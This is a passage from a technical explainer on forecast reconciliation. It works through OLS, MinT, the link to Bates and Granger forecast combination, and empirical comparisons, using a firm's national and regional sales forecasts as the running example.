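The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Cŷ is the incoherence, which is −6 for the firm. Actual sales satisfy the constraint, so the incoherence comes entirely from forecast errors.

The formula divides by CWC′, the variance of the incoherence across months. If the errors are independent, this variance is the sum of the three error variances.

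−WC′ has one entry for each forecast, the covariance between that forecast's error and the incoherence. If the errors are independent, the entries of WC′ are the forecasts' error variances, with a plus sign for the nation and a minus sign for the regions.

The whole adjustment therefore amounts to predicting each forecast's error from the incoherence and correcting for it, much as Bates and Granger's weights use the gap between head office's forecast and the consultant's to estimate head office's error. *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation* (2020) similarly describes the formula as a correction made up of the "coherency errors in the base forecasts".

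### The firm's reconciled forecasts

Suppose first that the firm has no record of past errors. It can treat the three forecasts as equally reliable and their errors as independent, which means replacing W with the identity matrix, a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. CWC′ is then 3, and each forecast absorbs a third of the 6-unit gap. The national forecast rises by 2 and the regional forecasts each fall by 2:

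(100, 46, 60) → (102, 44, 58)

This is OLS reconciliation, named after ordinary least squares. The squared adjustments sum to 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, the smallest sum possible for any coherent set of forecasts. Bottom-up changes only one forecast, but by 6, so its sum is 36.

Now suppose the record shows independent errors with variances of 4 for the nation and 1 for each region. CWC′ is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The national forecast therefore absorbs four sixths of the gap and each regional forecast one sixth:

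(100, 46, 60) → (104, 45, 59)

Only the relative sizes of the variances matter here. Variances of 16, 4 and 4 would give the same forecasts.

The error covariance matrix of the reconciled forecasts is W − WC′(CWC′)⁻¹CW. Assume that the errors are independent and that their true variances are 4 for the national forecast and 1 for each of the two regional forecasts. Reconciliation then reduces the national error variance to 4 − 16/6 = 1.33 and each regional one to 1 − 1/6 = 0.83, so their sum falls from 6 to 3. The table compares the methods under the same assumptions.

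| Method | Forecasts (nation, north, south) | National error variance | Error variance of each region | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 100, 46, 60 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Bottom-up | 106, 46, 60 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| OLS reconciliation | 102, 44, 58 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Reconciliation with the true W | 104, 45, 59 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 3 |

Bottom-up and OLS happen to have the same variances with these numbers. Both improve on the base forecasts for the nation but not for the regions. Only the last method improves all three forecasts.

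Covariances also affect the reconciled forecasts. If the two regional errors had a correlation of 0.5, the teams would often miss in the same direction, making the sum of their forecasts less reliable than before. CWC′ would rise to 7, and the reconciled forecasts would be 103.4, 44.7 and 58.7. The national forecast would move less towards the regional total of 106, and each regional forecast would move slightly more.

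### Bottom-up as a limiting case

The next table keeps the regional error variances at 1 and changes only the national one. All errors are again independent.

| National error variance | National forecast | North | South | Summed error variance before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 43 | 57 | 2 → 1 |
| 1 | 102 | 44 | 58 | 3 → 2 |
| 4 | 104 | 45 | 59 | 6 → 3 |
| 10 | 105 | 45.5 | 59.5 | 12 → 3.5 |
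| 100 | 105.9 | 45.9 | 59.9 | 102 → 3.9 |
| No limit | 106 | 46 | 60 | no limit → 4 |

As head office's forecast becomes worthless, the reconciled forecasts approach the bottom-up forecasts of 106, 46 and 60. Bottom-up is therefore the right method for a firm that knows nothing useful about the total beyond what its regional teams know.

At the other extreme, forecasters treat the national forecast as perfect and adjust only the regional forecasts to close the gap. Chen criticises her earlier study for making a similar assumption. It held the spending-based estimates fixed and removed the US discrepancy by adjusting only the income-based estimates. This assumed that the spending figures contained no errors, which the evidence did not support.

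The first row of the table keeps head office's 100 and takes 3 units off each regional forecast. Top-down forecasting would also keep the 100, but it ignores the regional forecasts and splits the total by past shares. No choice of W turns the formula into top-down forecasting with fixed shares, because the formula leaves coherent base forecasts unchanged. Top-down forecasting would change coherent forecasts of 100, 50 and 50 to 100, 45 and 55.

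### The regression of 2011

Hyndman and colleagues arrived at reconciliation by a different route. They wrote the base forecasts as a regression:

ŷ = Sβ + ε

Here β lists the expected sales in the most detailed series, and ε lists how far each base forecast is from the expected value of its series. The firm would have three observations (100, 46 and 60) and two unknowns (expected sales in the north and in the south). It would estimate the two unknowns and multiply the estimates by S to get three coherent forecasts.

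All the existing methods multiply the base forecasts by some matrix P to obtain forecasts for the bottom level, then add those up with S, so that ỹ = SPŷ. In the bottom-up method, P picks out the regional forecasts. In the top-down method, it multiplies the national forecast by the shares. The regression was a way to find the best P instead of choosing one by habit.

The best estimate requires the covariance matrix of ε, which Hyndman and colleagues call Σ. They doubted that anyone could obtain a good estimate of it for a hierarchy with thousands of series. They therefore assumed that the deviations in ε approximately add up in the same way as sales do. Under this assumption the matrix drops out of the calculation and ordinary least squares is optimal, whatever the variances and covariances at the bottom level. For the firm, P and S together give

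- national forecast = (2 × 100 + 46 + 60)/3 = 102
- northern forecast = (100 + 2 × 46 − 60)/3 = 44
- southern forecast = (100 − 46 + 2 × 60)/3 = 58

The assumption is hard to accept as a reason for ignoring past errors. Expected sales always add up. If the base forecasts' deviations from expected sales also added up, the base forecasts would too, and there would be nothing to reconcile. Hyndman and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is not exact but consider it approximately true for any reasonable set of base forecasts. Nguyen and colleagues give a better argument for OLS, which is that it can be used even when there is no record to judge the forecasters by.

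The same result can affect forecasters who do have a record. *Cross-temporal probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2023) extends the theorem to series linked both across regions and over time. If a forecaster estimates covariances only for the most detailed series and uses S to derive the rest, reconciliation with the resulting matrix is the same as OLS, so the estimated covariances have no effect on the reconciled forecasts.

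### Why Σ was out of reach, and what replaced it

Wickramasuriya and colleagues showed in their 2019 paper that Σ cannot be estimated in practice, whatever the size of the hierarchy, because the data do not contain enough information to identify it.

The firm's Σ contains three variances and three covariances. To estimate them directly, the firm would need to know how far each forecast was from expected sales, but it observes only actual sales. The forecasts give just one number about ε each month, the incoherence. Even a very long record of incoherence would give only its variance, and very different matrices can produce the same variance. For example, independent deviations with variances of 4, 1 and 1 produce an incoherence with a variance of 6, and so do independent deviations with variances of 1, 1 and 4. The reconciled forecasts are 104, 45 and 59 with the first set of variances, but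 101, 45 and 56 with the second.

Wickramasuriya and colleagues replaced Σ with W, the covariance matrix of the base forecast errors. Unlike national accountants, the firm can calculate these errors at the end of each month, so it has three errors to learn from each time instead of one.

W is generally a larger matrix than Σ, because a forecast error also includes the part of sales that nobody could have predicted. But the unpredictable parts of the three series add up, as sales themselves do, so they cancel out of the incoherence. If the unpredictable parts are unrelated to the forecasters' own deviations, both matrices give the same reconciled forecasts.

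Suppose Σ has variances of 4, 1 and 1 with no covariances, and each region's sales also have an independent unpredictable part with a variance of 10. The forecast errors then have variances of 24, 11 and 11, with covariances of 10 between the nation and each region. The formula still gives 104, 45 and 59. If the firm ignored the covariances and used only the error variances, it would get 103.1, 44.6 and 58.6.

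The new method is *MinT*, short for minimum trace. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which for an error covariance matrix is the summed error variance. MinT looks for the matrix P that makes this sum as small as possible while keeping the reconciled forecasts unbiased. The answer is

ỹ = S(S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′W⁻¹ŷ

This formula gives the same forecasts as the one with C. *FoReco and FoRecoML* (2026), a paper describing reconciliation software, calls Byron's version the projection approach and the version with S the structural approach.

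MinT gives the same answer whether a firm cares mostly about national sales or mostly about the regions. *An Alternative Proof of Minimum Trace Reconciliation* (Ando and Narita, 2022) shows this with a short proof of the MinT formula, which sets a derivative to zero and still works when some series count for more than others in the sum of error variances. The weights make no difference because MinT minimises the error variance of every series at once. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, no other unbiased linear method can bring the national error variance below 1.33, even by making the regional forecasts less accurate.

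### What MinT assumes

MinT is optimal only among methods that multiply the base forecasts by fixed numbers, add up the results and preserve unbiasedness. It requires three things, but normally distributed errors are not one of them.

The formula assumes that the base forecasts are unbiased. If head office's national forecast is always 6 units too low and the two regional forecasts are right on average, the formula still spreads the gap across all three forecasts. On average, the national forecast ends up 2 units too low and each regional forecast ends up 1 unit too low. The firm should correct known biases before it reconciles the forecasts.

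Wickramasuriya and colleagues assume that forecast errors average zero both overall and given everything known when the forecasts were made, including the past of all the other series. Nguyen and colleagues call this a very strong requirement. It means that the northern team has already used all the useful information in southern sales figures, which is unlikely if it forecasts from northern sales alone.

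MinT also requires W to be known. In practice the firm has to estimate it, and minimum variance is then no longer guaranteed.

The last requirement is that W has an inverse. W has no inverse if head office's forecast is the sum of the regional forecasts, because head office's error is then always the sum of the regional errors. In that case the forecasts already add up, so there is nothing to reconcile.

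The incoherence provides a rough check on some of these assumptions. Chen describes a test from Byron's later work. For the firm, the test statistic is the square of the incoherence divided by the incoherence's assumed variance. If the errors are normal and the assumptions hold, the statistic should on average equal the number of independent constraints. In Chen's US accounts, which had 134 constraints, it was 159.9, which is not high enough to reject unbiasedness at the 5% level.

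For the firm, the squared gap divided by its variance is 36/6 = 6 for a single constraint, which is high enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. With error variances of 4, 1 and 1, a gap of 6 units or more should occur in only about one month in seventy. Either the forecasters are less accurate than the firm believes, or at least one of them is biased. If all the variances are too small by the same factor, the reconciled forecasts are still right, but the firm should not trust the calculated error variance of 3. If head office is biased, the reconciled forecasts of 104, 45 and 59 are wrong as well.

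### Constraints that do not form a hierarchy

The derivation does not require one total with parts below it. The constraint could link twelve monthly forecasts to a forecast for the year. *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation* (2021) notes that the formula was already well known for adjusting noisy data across series and over time, and cites Denton (1971) and Chow and Lin (1971) alongside Stone and Byron.

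GDP is the standard example of a total that can be split into parts in more than one way. It equals consumption plus investment, government spending and net exports, and it also equals the sum of various kinds of income. In an economy with only two components on each side, a forecaster might forecast GDP of 100, consumption of 70, investment of 36, wages of 60 and profits of 38. The consumption and investment forecasts add up to 106, and the wage and profit forecasts add up to 98.

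If the forecaster applied OLS reconciliation to the spending side alone, GDP would be 102. On the income side alone, it would be 99.3. Each side would be coherent, but the forecaster would have two different forecasts of GDP. *Fully reconciled GDP forecasts from Income and Expenditure sides* (2020) addresses this problem by imposing the constraints from both sides together. In the small example, C then has two rows:

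| | GDP | Consumption | Investment | Wages | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending constraint | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Income constraint | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Base forecast | 100 | 70 | 36 | 60 | 38 |
| OLS reconciled forecast | 101 | 67.5 | 33.5 | 61.5 | 39.5 |

Most of the adjustment is to the component forecasts. The GDP forecast changes by only 1, because the spending forecasts imply a higher figure and the income forecasts imply a lower one.

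The form y = Sb is awkward here because no set of series is the natural bottom level. Consumption, investment and wages determine the other two series, but profits then equal consumption plus investment minus wages, which puts a −1 in the summing matrix. With the form Cy = 0, the forecaster only has to list the identities.

Some identities are not linear. A firm's revenue is its average price multiplied by the number of units sold, so forecasts of the three can be inconsistent. *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (2025) again selects the coherent set closest to the base forecasts, with distances weighted by a matrix such as W. The coherent sets now form a curved surface, and how far each forecast moves depends on the slope of the surface at the reconciled point.

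## Reconciliation read as Bates and Granger's average

With error variances of 4 for the nation and 1 for each region, MinT changed the firm's forecasts from 100, 46 and 60 to 104, 45 and 59. The firm could have reached the same figures by applying Bates and Granger's formula once to each series.

Hollyman and colleagues connected reconciliation to Bates and Granger's average in 2021. They claim that a constraint supplies an indirect forecast of each series, and that reconciliation averages that forecast with the direct one.

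### The firm's forecasts as three averages

The table applies the claim to the firm. Error variances are in brackets, and the three base forecasts have independent errors.

| Series | Direct forecast | Indirect forecast | Weights (direct, indirect) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 100 (4) | 46 + 60 = 106 (2) | 1/3, 2/3 | 104 |
| North | 46 (1) | 100 − 60 = 40 (5) | 5/6, 1/6 | 45 |
| South | 60 (1) | 100 − 46 = 54 (5) | 5/6, 1/6 | 59 |

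An indirect forecast contains the errors of all the forecasts that go into it. When those errors are independent, their variances add, even if one forecast is subtracted from another. The indirect forecast for the north therefore has an error variance of 4 + 1 = 5. Its error is independent of the northern team's error, so Bates and Granger's weights are inversely proportional to the two variances. The averages also have the same error variances as MinT's forecasts, 1.33 for the nation and 0.83 for each region.

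The two methods also match when the regional errors are correlated. If the two regional errors have a correlation of 0.5, the errors of the direct and indirect forecasts for the north have a covariance of −0.5. Bates and Granger's formula then gives the indirect forecast a weight of (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 5 + 1) = 0.21, and the average is 44.7, the same result as the reconciliation formula.

The three separate averages add up because the weights on the indirect forecasts sum to one. Tommaso Di Fonzo and Daniele Girolimetto, in *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation*, write out the case of a total with two parts for any three error variances. If the errors are independent, the weight on each indirect forecast is the series' own error variance divided by the sum of all three. For the firm, these weights are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. Moving any one forecast all the way from direct to indirect would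 close the 6-unit gap alone, so each weight is also the share of the gap that the forecast absorbs. Together, the three adjustments therefore close the gap exactly.

### The general proof

The argument extends to any number of series and constraints. A linear forecast of series i is a weighted sum of the base forecasts, g′ŷ, with fixed weights g. If the base forecasts are unbiased, this new forecast is unbiased for all possible levels of sales only if g′μ = μᵢ for every coherent set of expected values μ.

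Let the list dᵢ have a 1 for series i and zeros elsewhere, so that dᵢ′μ = μᵢ. Then (g − dᵢ)′μ = 0 whenever Cμ = 0. The only lists with this property are weighted sums of the rows of C, so g = dᵢ + C′λ for some numbers λ. Every unbiased linear forecast of series i therefore has the form

ŷᵢ + λ′Cŷ

For the north, this is 46 − 6λ. Setting λ to 0 gives the direct forecast of 46, and setting it to 1 gives the indirect forecast of 40. Any other value gives a weighted average of the two, where λ is the weight on the indirect forecast and may be negative or greater than one. Finding the best unbiased linear forecast of northern sales is therefore Bates and Granger's problem.

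The solution takes three steps. Let e be the list of base forecast errors. Since Cy = 0, the incoherence Cŷ equals −Ce, and the error of the new forecast is eᵢ + λ′Ce. Its variance is

Wᵢᵢ + 2λ′CWᵢ + λ′CWC′λ

where Wᵢ is column i of the error covariance matrix and Wᵢᵢ is the error variance of series i. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = −(CWC′)⁻¹CWᵢ, and the best forecast is

ŷᵢ − Wᵢ′C′(CWC′)⁻¹Cŷ

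This is row i of the reconciliation formula. MinT therefore solves Bates and Granger's problem for every series at once.

The three new forecasts add up, even though the calculation didn't require them to. If the error of the best northern forecast were still correlated with the incoherence, the firm could use the incoherence to improve the forecast further. At the optimum, therefore, none of the three errors is correlated with the incoherence, and neither is any gap that remains between the new forecasts. Any such gap would be a fixed multiple of the original incoherence, so it can be uncorrelated with the incoherence only if it is zero.

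### More than one indirect forecast

Larger hierarchies provide several indirect forecasts of the same series. Suppose the north consists of a coastal and an inland district, with base forecasts of 20 and 24, and the south consists of an eastern and a western district, with base forecasts of 36 and 29. The base forecasts are still 100 for the nation, 46 for the north and 60 for the south. For simplicity, assume all seven forecasts have independent errors with a variance of 1.

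Li and colleagues prove that a series at the bottom of a hierarchy has at most one more independent forecast than there are sums in the hierarchy. Here there are three sums, so the coastal district has four:

| Forecast of coastal sales | Value | Error variance | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own base forecast | 20 | 1 | 13/21 |
| North − inland | 46 − 24 = 22 | 2 | 5/21 |
| Nation − three other districts | 100 − 24 − 36 − 29 = 11 | 4 | 1/21 |
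| Nation − south − inland | 100 − 60 − 24 = 16 | 3 | 2/21 |

The weighted average is 19.7, the same as the reconciled forecast. Weights inversely proportional to the variances would give 18.8. Those weights would be wrong because all three indirect forecasts contain the error of the inland forecast, and the last two also share the national error. The optimal weights therefore give the last two forecasts less influence.

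Any other unbiased linear forecast of coastal sales is a combination of these four. Li and colleagues use this to prove that every unbiased linear reconciliation method is equivalent to combining the candidates for each district and adding up the results. They also show that the firm can find the best weights one district at a time. Covariances between candidates for different districts don't affect the optimum, for the same reason that the three averages in the smaller example added up without coordination.

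### From two models to one constraint

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose the firm ignores its regions and has only head office's forecast of 100 and the consultant's of 106. It can treat these as forecasts of two quantities, "national sales according to head office" and "national sales according to the consultant", which must always be equal. The constraint is

y₁ − y₂ = 0, so C has the single row (1, −1)

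The base forecasts miss this constraint by −6. With error variances of 4 and 9 and a correlation of 0.2, the covariance is 1.2, and the parts of the reconciliation formula are:

- CWC′ = 4 + 9 − 2 × 1.2 = 10.6
- WC′ = (4 − 1.2, 1.2 − 9) = (2.8, −7.8)

Head office's forecast rises by 6 × 2.8/10.6 = 1.6, and the consultant's falls by 6 × 7.8/10.6 = 4.4. Both become 101.6, the combined forecast from Bates and Granger's method. The consultant's weight is 2.8/10.6 = 0.26, as before.

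With m models, the constraints say that all m quantities are equal. In the form y = Sb, the list b then contains one number, actual sales, and S is a column of m ones. Replacing S by 1 in the MinT formula gives

1(1′W⁻¹1)⁻¹1′W⁻¹ŷ

The first 1 copies the result m times. The rest averages the base forecasts using the optimal weights that Dickinson derived in 1975 for combining several forecasts. Forecast combination is therefore reconciliation under the constraint that all the forecasts must be equal.

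### Equal weights break the total

Bates and Granger gave two forecasts equal weights when there was no record to judge them by. If the firm did the same with its direct and indirect forecasts, it would get 103 for the nation, 43 for the north and 57 for the south. The regional forecasts would add up to 100, which is 3 less than the national forecast.

The weights on the three indirect forecasts are now each one half, so they sum to 1.5. The adjustments are therefore one and a half times the size needed to close the gap, which changes from −6 to +3. The regional forecasts also become less accurate. With error variances of 4, 1 and 1, each regional average has an error variance of (1 + 5)/4 = 1.5, compared with 1 for the regional team's own forecast.

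Hollyman and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging whole coherent sets of forecasts. The first set keeps the national forecast of 100 and makes the regions fit it, in proportion to their error variances, which gives (100, 43, 57). Unlike top-down forecasting with past shares, this set is unbiased whenever the base forecasts are. The second set is the bottom-up one, (106, 46, 60). Their average is

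(103, 44.5, 58.5)

The average is coherent because averaging two sets of forecasts that satisfy the same linear constraint gives a set that also satisfies it. Its summed error variance is 3.25, compared with 3 for MinT and 6 for the base forecasts.

The firm can calculate this average without estimating head office's accuracy. Using the average amounts to assuming that head office's forecast is as accurate as the sum of the regional forecasts. If the national variance were 2 instead of 4, and the errors were independent, the average would be identical to MinT.

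In a larger hierarchy, Hollyman and colleagues form one set for each level. They hold the base forecasts at that level fixed, adjust the most detailed forecasts to match, and add up the results for the remaining series. They then take a simple average of all the sets, including the bottom-up one. For the example with four districts, this gives:

| Forecasts held fixed | National forecast | Coastal forecast |
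|---|---|---|
| Nation | 100 | 17.75 |
| Regions | 106 | 21 |
| Districts | 109 | 20 |
| Average of the three sets | 105 | 19.6 |
| MinT | 103 | 19.7 |

The coastal forecast is nearly the same as MinT's, but the national one is 2 units higher. Every base forecast has an error variance of 1, so the sum of four district forecasts has an error variance of 4, yet it gets the same weight as head office's own forecast, which has a variance of 1.

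Li and colleagues raise three objections to this method as a general account of reconciliation. It leaves out some indirect forecasts, such as the national forecast minus the southern and inland forecasts. It finds weights separately for each level and then averages the results, which may not give the best weights overall. It also assumes that the errors at the most detailed level are uncorrelated. These objections do not affect the general proof above, which uses every constraint and allows any covariances.

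### What Di Fonzo and Girolimetto added

Di Fonzo and Girolimetto developed the method in their 2021 paper and later in a chapter of Girolimetto's doctoral thesis, *Forecast reconciliation*. They showed that each of Hollyman and colleagues' sets solves a least-squares problem like Byron's, except that the forecasts at a chosen level stay fixed. Written this way, the method can use covariances as well as variances.

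They also let the higher-level forecasts change. For a total and its parts with no levels in between, this version is the same as optimal reconciliation if both use the same error covariance matrix. The firm would get 104 for the total and 45 and 59 for its parts. With intermediate levels, reconciling each level separately and averaging the results generally gives different forecasts from optimal reconciliation.

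In another variant, Di Fonzo and Girolimetto leave the bottom-up set out of the average because, unlike the other sets, it uses no information from higher levels. For the firm, this would leave only the set that keeps head office's 100.

They also point out that the method can produce negative sales forecasts. Suppose the firm has a third, small region with a forecast of 2 units, alongside the two forecasts of 46 and 60, while head office still forecasts a total of 100. The indirect forecast for the small region is 100 − 46 − 60 = −6. If the three regional forecasts are equally reliable and the firm keeps the total of 100, the small region gets two thirds of 2 plus one third of −6, or −0.7 units. Both weights are positive, so forbidding negative weights would not help. The firm has to separately require the forecasts to be nonnegative.

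### How accurate the averages were

Hollyman and colleagues tested their method on Australian tourism. The data are monthly counts of nights visitors spent in each region from 1998 to 2016, divided by purpose of travel. There are 304 detailed series and 221 sums. For each of 132 starting months, they used the previous 96 months to forecast up to a year ahead. They made the base forecasts with exponential smoothing.

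According to their abstract, simple combinations gave significant improvements "where noise levels are highest". *Forecast reconciliation* repeats the experiment with a different measure of accuracy. For each series, it divides the mean squared error of the new forecasts by that of the base forecasts, then takes the geometric mean of these ratios across series. The table shows the resulting reductions over horizons of one to twelve months.

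| Method | Forecasts used for the detailed series | All series | Sums | Detailed series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinT | Exponential smoothing | 2.4% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Average of coherent sets | Exponential smoothing and seasonal averages | 2.9% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Average of coherent sets | Exponential smoothing | 2.0% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Average of coherent sets | Seasonal averages | 1.8% | 4.5% | −0.2% |

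The second row is Hollyman and colleagues' original version. It was slightly more accurate than MinT overall, although MinT was slightly more accurate for forecasts one month ahead. However, the original version had an extra source of information. It used exponential smoothing for the bottom-up set and seasonal averages of past observations as the detailed forecasts in all the other sets, while MinT used only exponential smoothing.

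When the averages used exponential smoothing throughout, the overall reduction fell to 2.0%, below MinT's 2.4%. The last two rows exclude negative forecasts and the first two do not, but excluding them slightly improved the methods overall, so this difference does not explain why the average of coherent sets did worse than MinT.

The original method therefore seems to have done better because it used two models of the same detailed series, which is combination in Bates and Granger's sense. The thesis improved on the result by reconciling once with each model's forecasts and then averaging the two reconciled sets.

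Letting the higher-level forecasts change did not help in this experiment. With exponential smoothing, the reduction was 1.1%, compared with 2.0% when each set held one level fixed. This may be because the method used variances but not covariances. If many detailed forecasts tend to miss in the same direction, ignoring their covariances makes their sum look more reliable than it is, and the higher-level forecasts move too far towards it.

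Leaving out the bottom-up set improved the averages slightly, from 2.0% to 2.1% with exponential smoothing and from 1.8% to 2.0% with seasonal averages. Negative forecasts were a problem. When the national forecast stayed fixed, at least one forecast was negative in 84 of the 132 rounds, and in the worst round 47 of the 525 forecasts were negative.

Li and colleagues found much weaker results for these methods on two other Australian datasets. One contains daily electricity generation by energy source, with 23 series and forecasts up to a week ahead. The other contains monthly unemployment by state and by how long people had been looking for work, with 63 series and forecasts up to a year ahead. Li and colleagues used Box-Jenkins models for the base forecasts and measured accuracy by root mean squared error. The table shows the change in this error relative to the base forecasts, so negative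 figures are improvements.

| Method | Electricity, all series | Unemployment, all series | Unemployment, national total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | +4.7% | +27.1% | +70.7% |
| Hollyman and colleagues | +0.7% | +15.0% | +53.2% |
| Di Fonzo and Girolimetto's variant | −1.0% | +3.4% | +34.8% |
| OLS reconciliation | −1.6% | −7.6% | +10.5% |
| MinT | −4.2% | −0.4% | +28.8% |

In the unemployment data, adding up the detailed forecasts gave a very poor forecast of the national total, so the levels were not equally accurate. Simple averages across levels work best when the levels are about equally accurate, just as equal weights work best for two models of similar accuracy. Even so, Hollyman and colleagues' method lowered the error for the most detailed series by 5.4%, and Di Fonzo and Girolimetto's variant lowered it by 8.8%.

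MinT also made the national unemployment forecast worse, which can happen because Li and colleagues had to estimate the error covariance matrix.

### When an indirect forecast adds little

An indirect forecast, like a second model, is most useful when its errors are not closely related to those of the direct forecast. Suppose head office builds its national forecast from the same sales reports that the regional teams use, and that the national forecast and the regional total both have an error variance of 4, with a correlation of 0.9 between their errors. The best weights are one half each, which give a combined variance of 4 × 1.9/2 = 3.8, compared with 2 if the errors were uncorrelated.

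The firm could see this in its record of incoherence. With a correlation of 0.9, the incoherence has a variance of 4 + 4 − 7.2 = 0.8, so the forecasts usually differ by less than 1 unit and reconciliation changes them little.

An indirect forecast may also be too inaccurate to help much. Suppose a national total is the sum of a hundred districts, and the forecast errors are independent, with variance 1 for each district and 100 for the nation. The sum of the district forecasts is as accurate as the national forecast, so combining them lowers the national error variance from 100 to 50. But the indirect forecast for any one district subtracts the 99 other district forecasts from the national one, which gives it an error variance of 199. Its best weight is 1/200, and it lowers the district's error variance only from 1 to 0.995.

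This helps explain why MinT reduced errors in the tourism data by 4.4% for the sums but only 0.9% for the detailed series. Real hierarchies have intermediate levels, which can provide better indirect forecasts than the national total does. The coastal district's most useful indirect forecast came from its own region.

Indirect forecasts can also have negative weights, as the consultant's forecast did. If the regional total had the consultant's error variance of 9 and a correlation of 0.8 with head office's forecast, the reconciled national forecast would again be 98.6. The regional forecasts would have to fall by a total of 7.4 units to match it. A manager who expects a forecast between 100 and 106 would probably object, even though 98.6 is the best estimate.

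### What remains different

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo call a combination "local" if the new forecast of a series depends only on base forecasts of that series. Reconciliation, unlike Bates and Granger's method, is not local. If the southern team becomes too optimistic and raises its forecast by 6 units, the indirect forecast for the north falls by 6 and the reconciled northern forecast falls by 1, even though nothing has changed in the north.

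This can make reconciled forecasts hard to defend to the people who use them. Li and colleagues give the example of a retailer whose forecast for bottled water in one store changes because of forecasts for unrelated products or distant regions. Writing the adjustment as an average at least shows the retailer which indirect forecasts caused it and how much weight each received.

The firm also has less freedom to choose the weights. With two models for each of several unrelated products, it could use equal weights for one product and rely only on the better model for another. With the total and its two regions, choosing the weights for two series determines the third. If the firm gives the direct and indirect forecasts equal weights in both regions, the combined regional forecasts are 43 and 57. The national forecast must then be 100, so the regional teams' total gets no weight.

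## Coherence and accuracy as separate properties

Reconciliation restricts the weights the firm can choose so that the forecasts add up, but this does not by itself make them accurate. Suppose the month ends with national sales of 101, with 45 in the north and 56 in the south. The table compares four sets of forecasts with that outcome.

| Forecasts (nation, north, south) | Incoherence | Summed squared error |
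|---|---|---|
| 101, 45, 57 | −1 | 1 |
| 100, 46, 60 | −6 | 18 |
| 102, 44, 58 | 0 | 6 |
| 130, 60, 70 | 0 | 1,262 |

The first set does not add up but is almost perfect, while the last adds up and is useless.

Incoherence sets a minimum on the forecast errors. If the forecast of the total differs from the sum of the two component forecasts by 6 units, the squared errors must sum to at least 12, because the smallest errors that could produce that gap are 2 units in each of the three forecasts. Coherent forecasts can have errors of any size, provided the error in the total equals the sum of the errors in the components.

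### Who needs forecasts that add up

Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025), in *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation*, distinguish an "existential" reason to reconcile forecasts from a "utilitarian" one. The existential reason applies when forecasts that break the constraint are of little or no use. The utilitarian reason is that imposing a true constraint may reduce forecast errors.

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo name resource allocation, accounting and institutional reporting as uses that need the constraints to hold exactly. If a finance director bases regional budgets on sales of 106 units but expects revenue from 100, the director has promised money that the firm does not expect to earn. A grid operator has to keep generation equal to demand, so the output it schedules from individual power plants must add up to its forecast of total demand. A finance ministry that publishes a GDP forecast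 alongside its components needs the components to sum to the total.

Someone who uses only one series has no such need. For the manager of the northern warehouse, who has to decide how much stock to order there, the reconciled forecast of 44 is better than the original 46 only if reconciled forecasts tend to be closer to northern sales.

A user who needs coherence still has to choose among many coherent plans. *Coherence is not enough* gives an example with two stores, whose expected demands are 40 and 60 units with variances of 400 and 100. Management allows 85 units of stock in total. Each missing unit costs 9 at the first store and 1.5 at the second, and each unsold unit costs 1 at either store. The table shows five of the paper's six ways to reach a total of 85.

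| How to reach 85 | Store 1 | Store 2 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust both forecasts equally, as in OLS | 32.5 | 52.5 | 123 |
| Adjust in proportion to the variances | 28.0 | 57.0 | 144 |
| Expected demand if total demand is exactly 85 | 27.5 | 57.5 | 147 |
| Half for each store | 42.5 | 42.5 | 97 |
| Lowest expected cost | 51.1 | 33.9 | 91 |

The two methods that take the variances into account produce the most expensive stock plans. They cut the first store's figure most because its demand is the most uncertain, but running out also costs most there. Splitting the stock in half costs only 6% more than the best plan. All five would pass a check that the figures add up.

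### What averaging does to coherence

Suppose the firm has two models that each forecast all three series. Model A forecasts 100 for the nation, 40 for the north and 60 for the south, and model B forecasts 110, 50 and 60, so both are coherent. If the firm gives model A the weight w and model B the weight 1 − w for every series, the combined forecasts are 110 − 10w, 50 − 10w and 60, which add up for any w.

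The incoherence of a weighted average of forecasts is the same weighted average of the individual forecasts' incoherences. Both are zero here, so the combined forecast is also coherent. If the two models' forecasts had missed the constraint by −6 and +2, their equally weighted average would have missed it by −2.

Bates and Granger's method chooses weights separately for each series. Suppose model A's error variances are 4 in the north and 1 in the south, model B's are 1 and 4, and all these errors are independent. Model B gets a weight of 0.8 in the north, which gives a forecast of 48. In the south the weights make no difference this month because both models forecast 60. For national sales both models have an error variance of 5, so each gets a weight of one half. The combined national forecast is therefore 105, but the regional forecasts sum to 108.

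The 3-unit gap equals the difference between model A's national and northern weights (0.5 − 0.2) multiplied by the 10 units by which the models disagree. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo note that averaging reconciled sets of forecasts gives a coherent result only when every series uses the same weights.

| Weights | Forecasts (nation, north, south) | Error variances | Sum | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
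| One half for every series | 105, 45, 60 | 2.5, 1.25, 1.25 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Best weights for each series | 105, 48, 60 | 2.5, 0.8, 0.8 | 4.1 | No |
| Best weights for each region, then added up | 108, 48, 60 | 1.6, 0.8, 0.8 | 3.2 | Yes |

One half is the best common weight in this example, but it gives less accurate regional forecasts than separate weights do. With separate weights, the combined regional forecasts don't add up to the combined national forecast. Using their sum as the national forecast makes the forecasts coherent. It also improves accuracy here, because the regional records show where each model is strong, while the two models look equally good in the national record.

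### Why OLS cannot raise the summed squared error

*Forecast reconciliation: A geometric view with new insights on bias correction* (Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2021) uses geometry to explain how reconciliation affects accuracy. Each set of three numbers is a point in space, with one axis for each series, and the sets that add up form a plane. The base forecasts lie off the plane, and OLS reconciliation moves them at a right angle to it, to the nearest point on the plane.

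The outcome also lies on the plane, because actual sales add up. The base forecasts, the reconciled forecasts and the outcome are therefore the corners of a right-angled triangle, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

summed squared error before = summed squared error after + sum of squared adjustments

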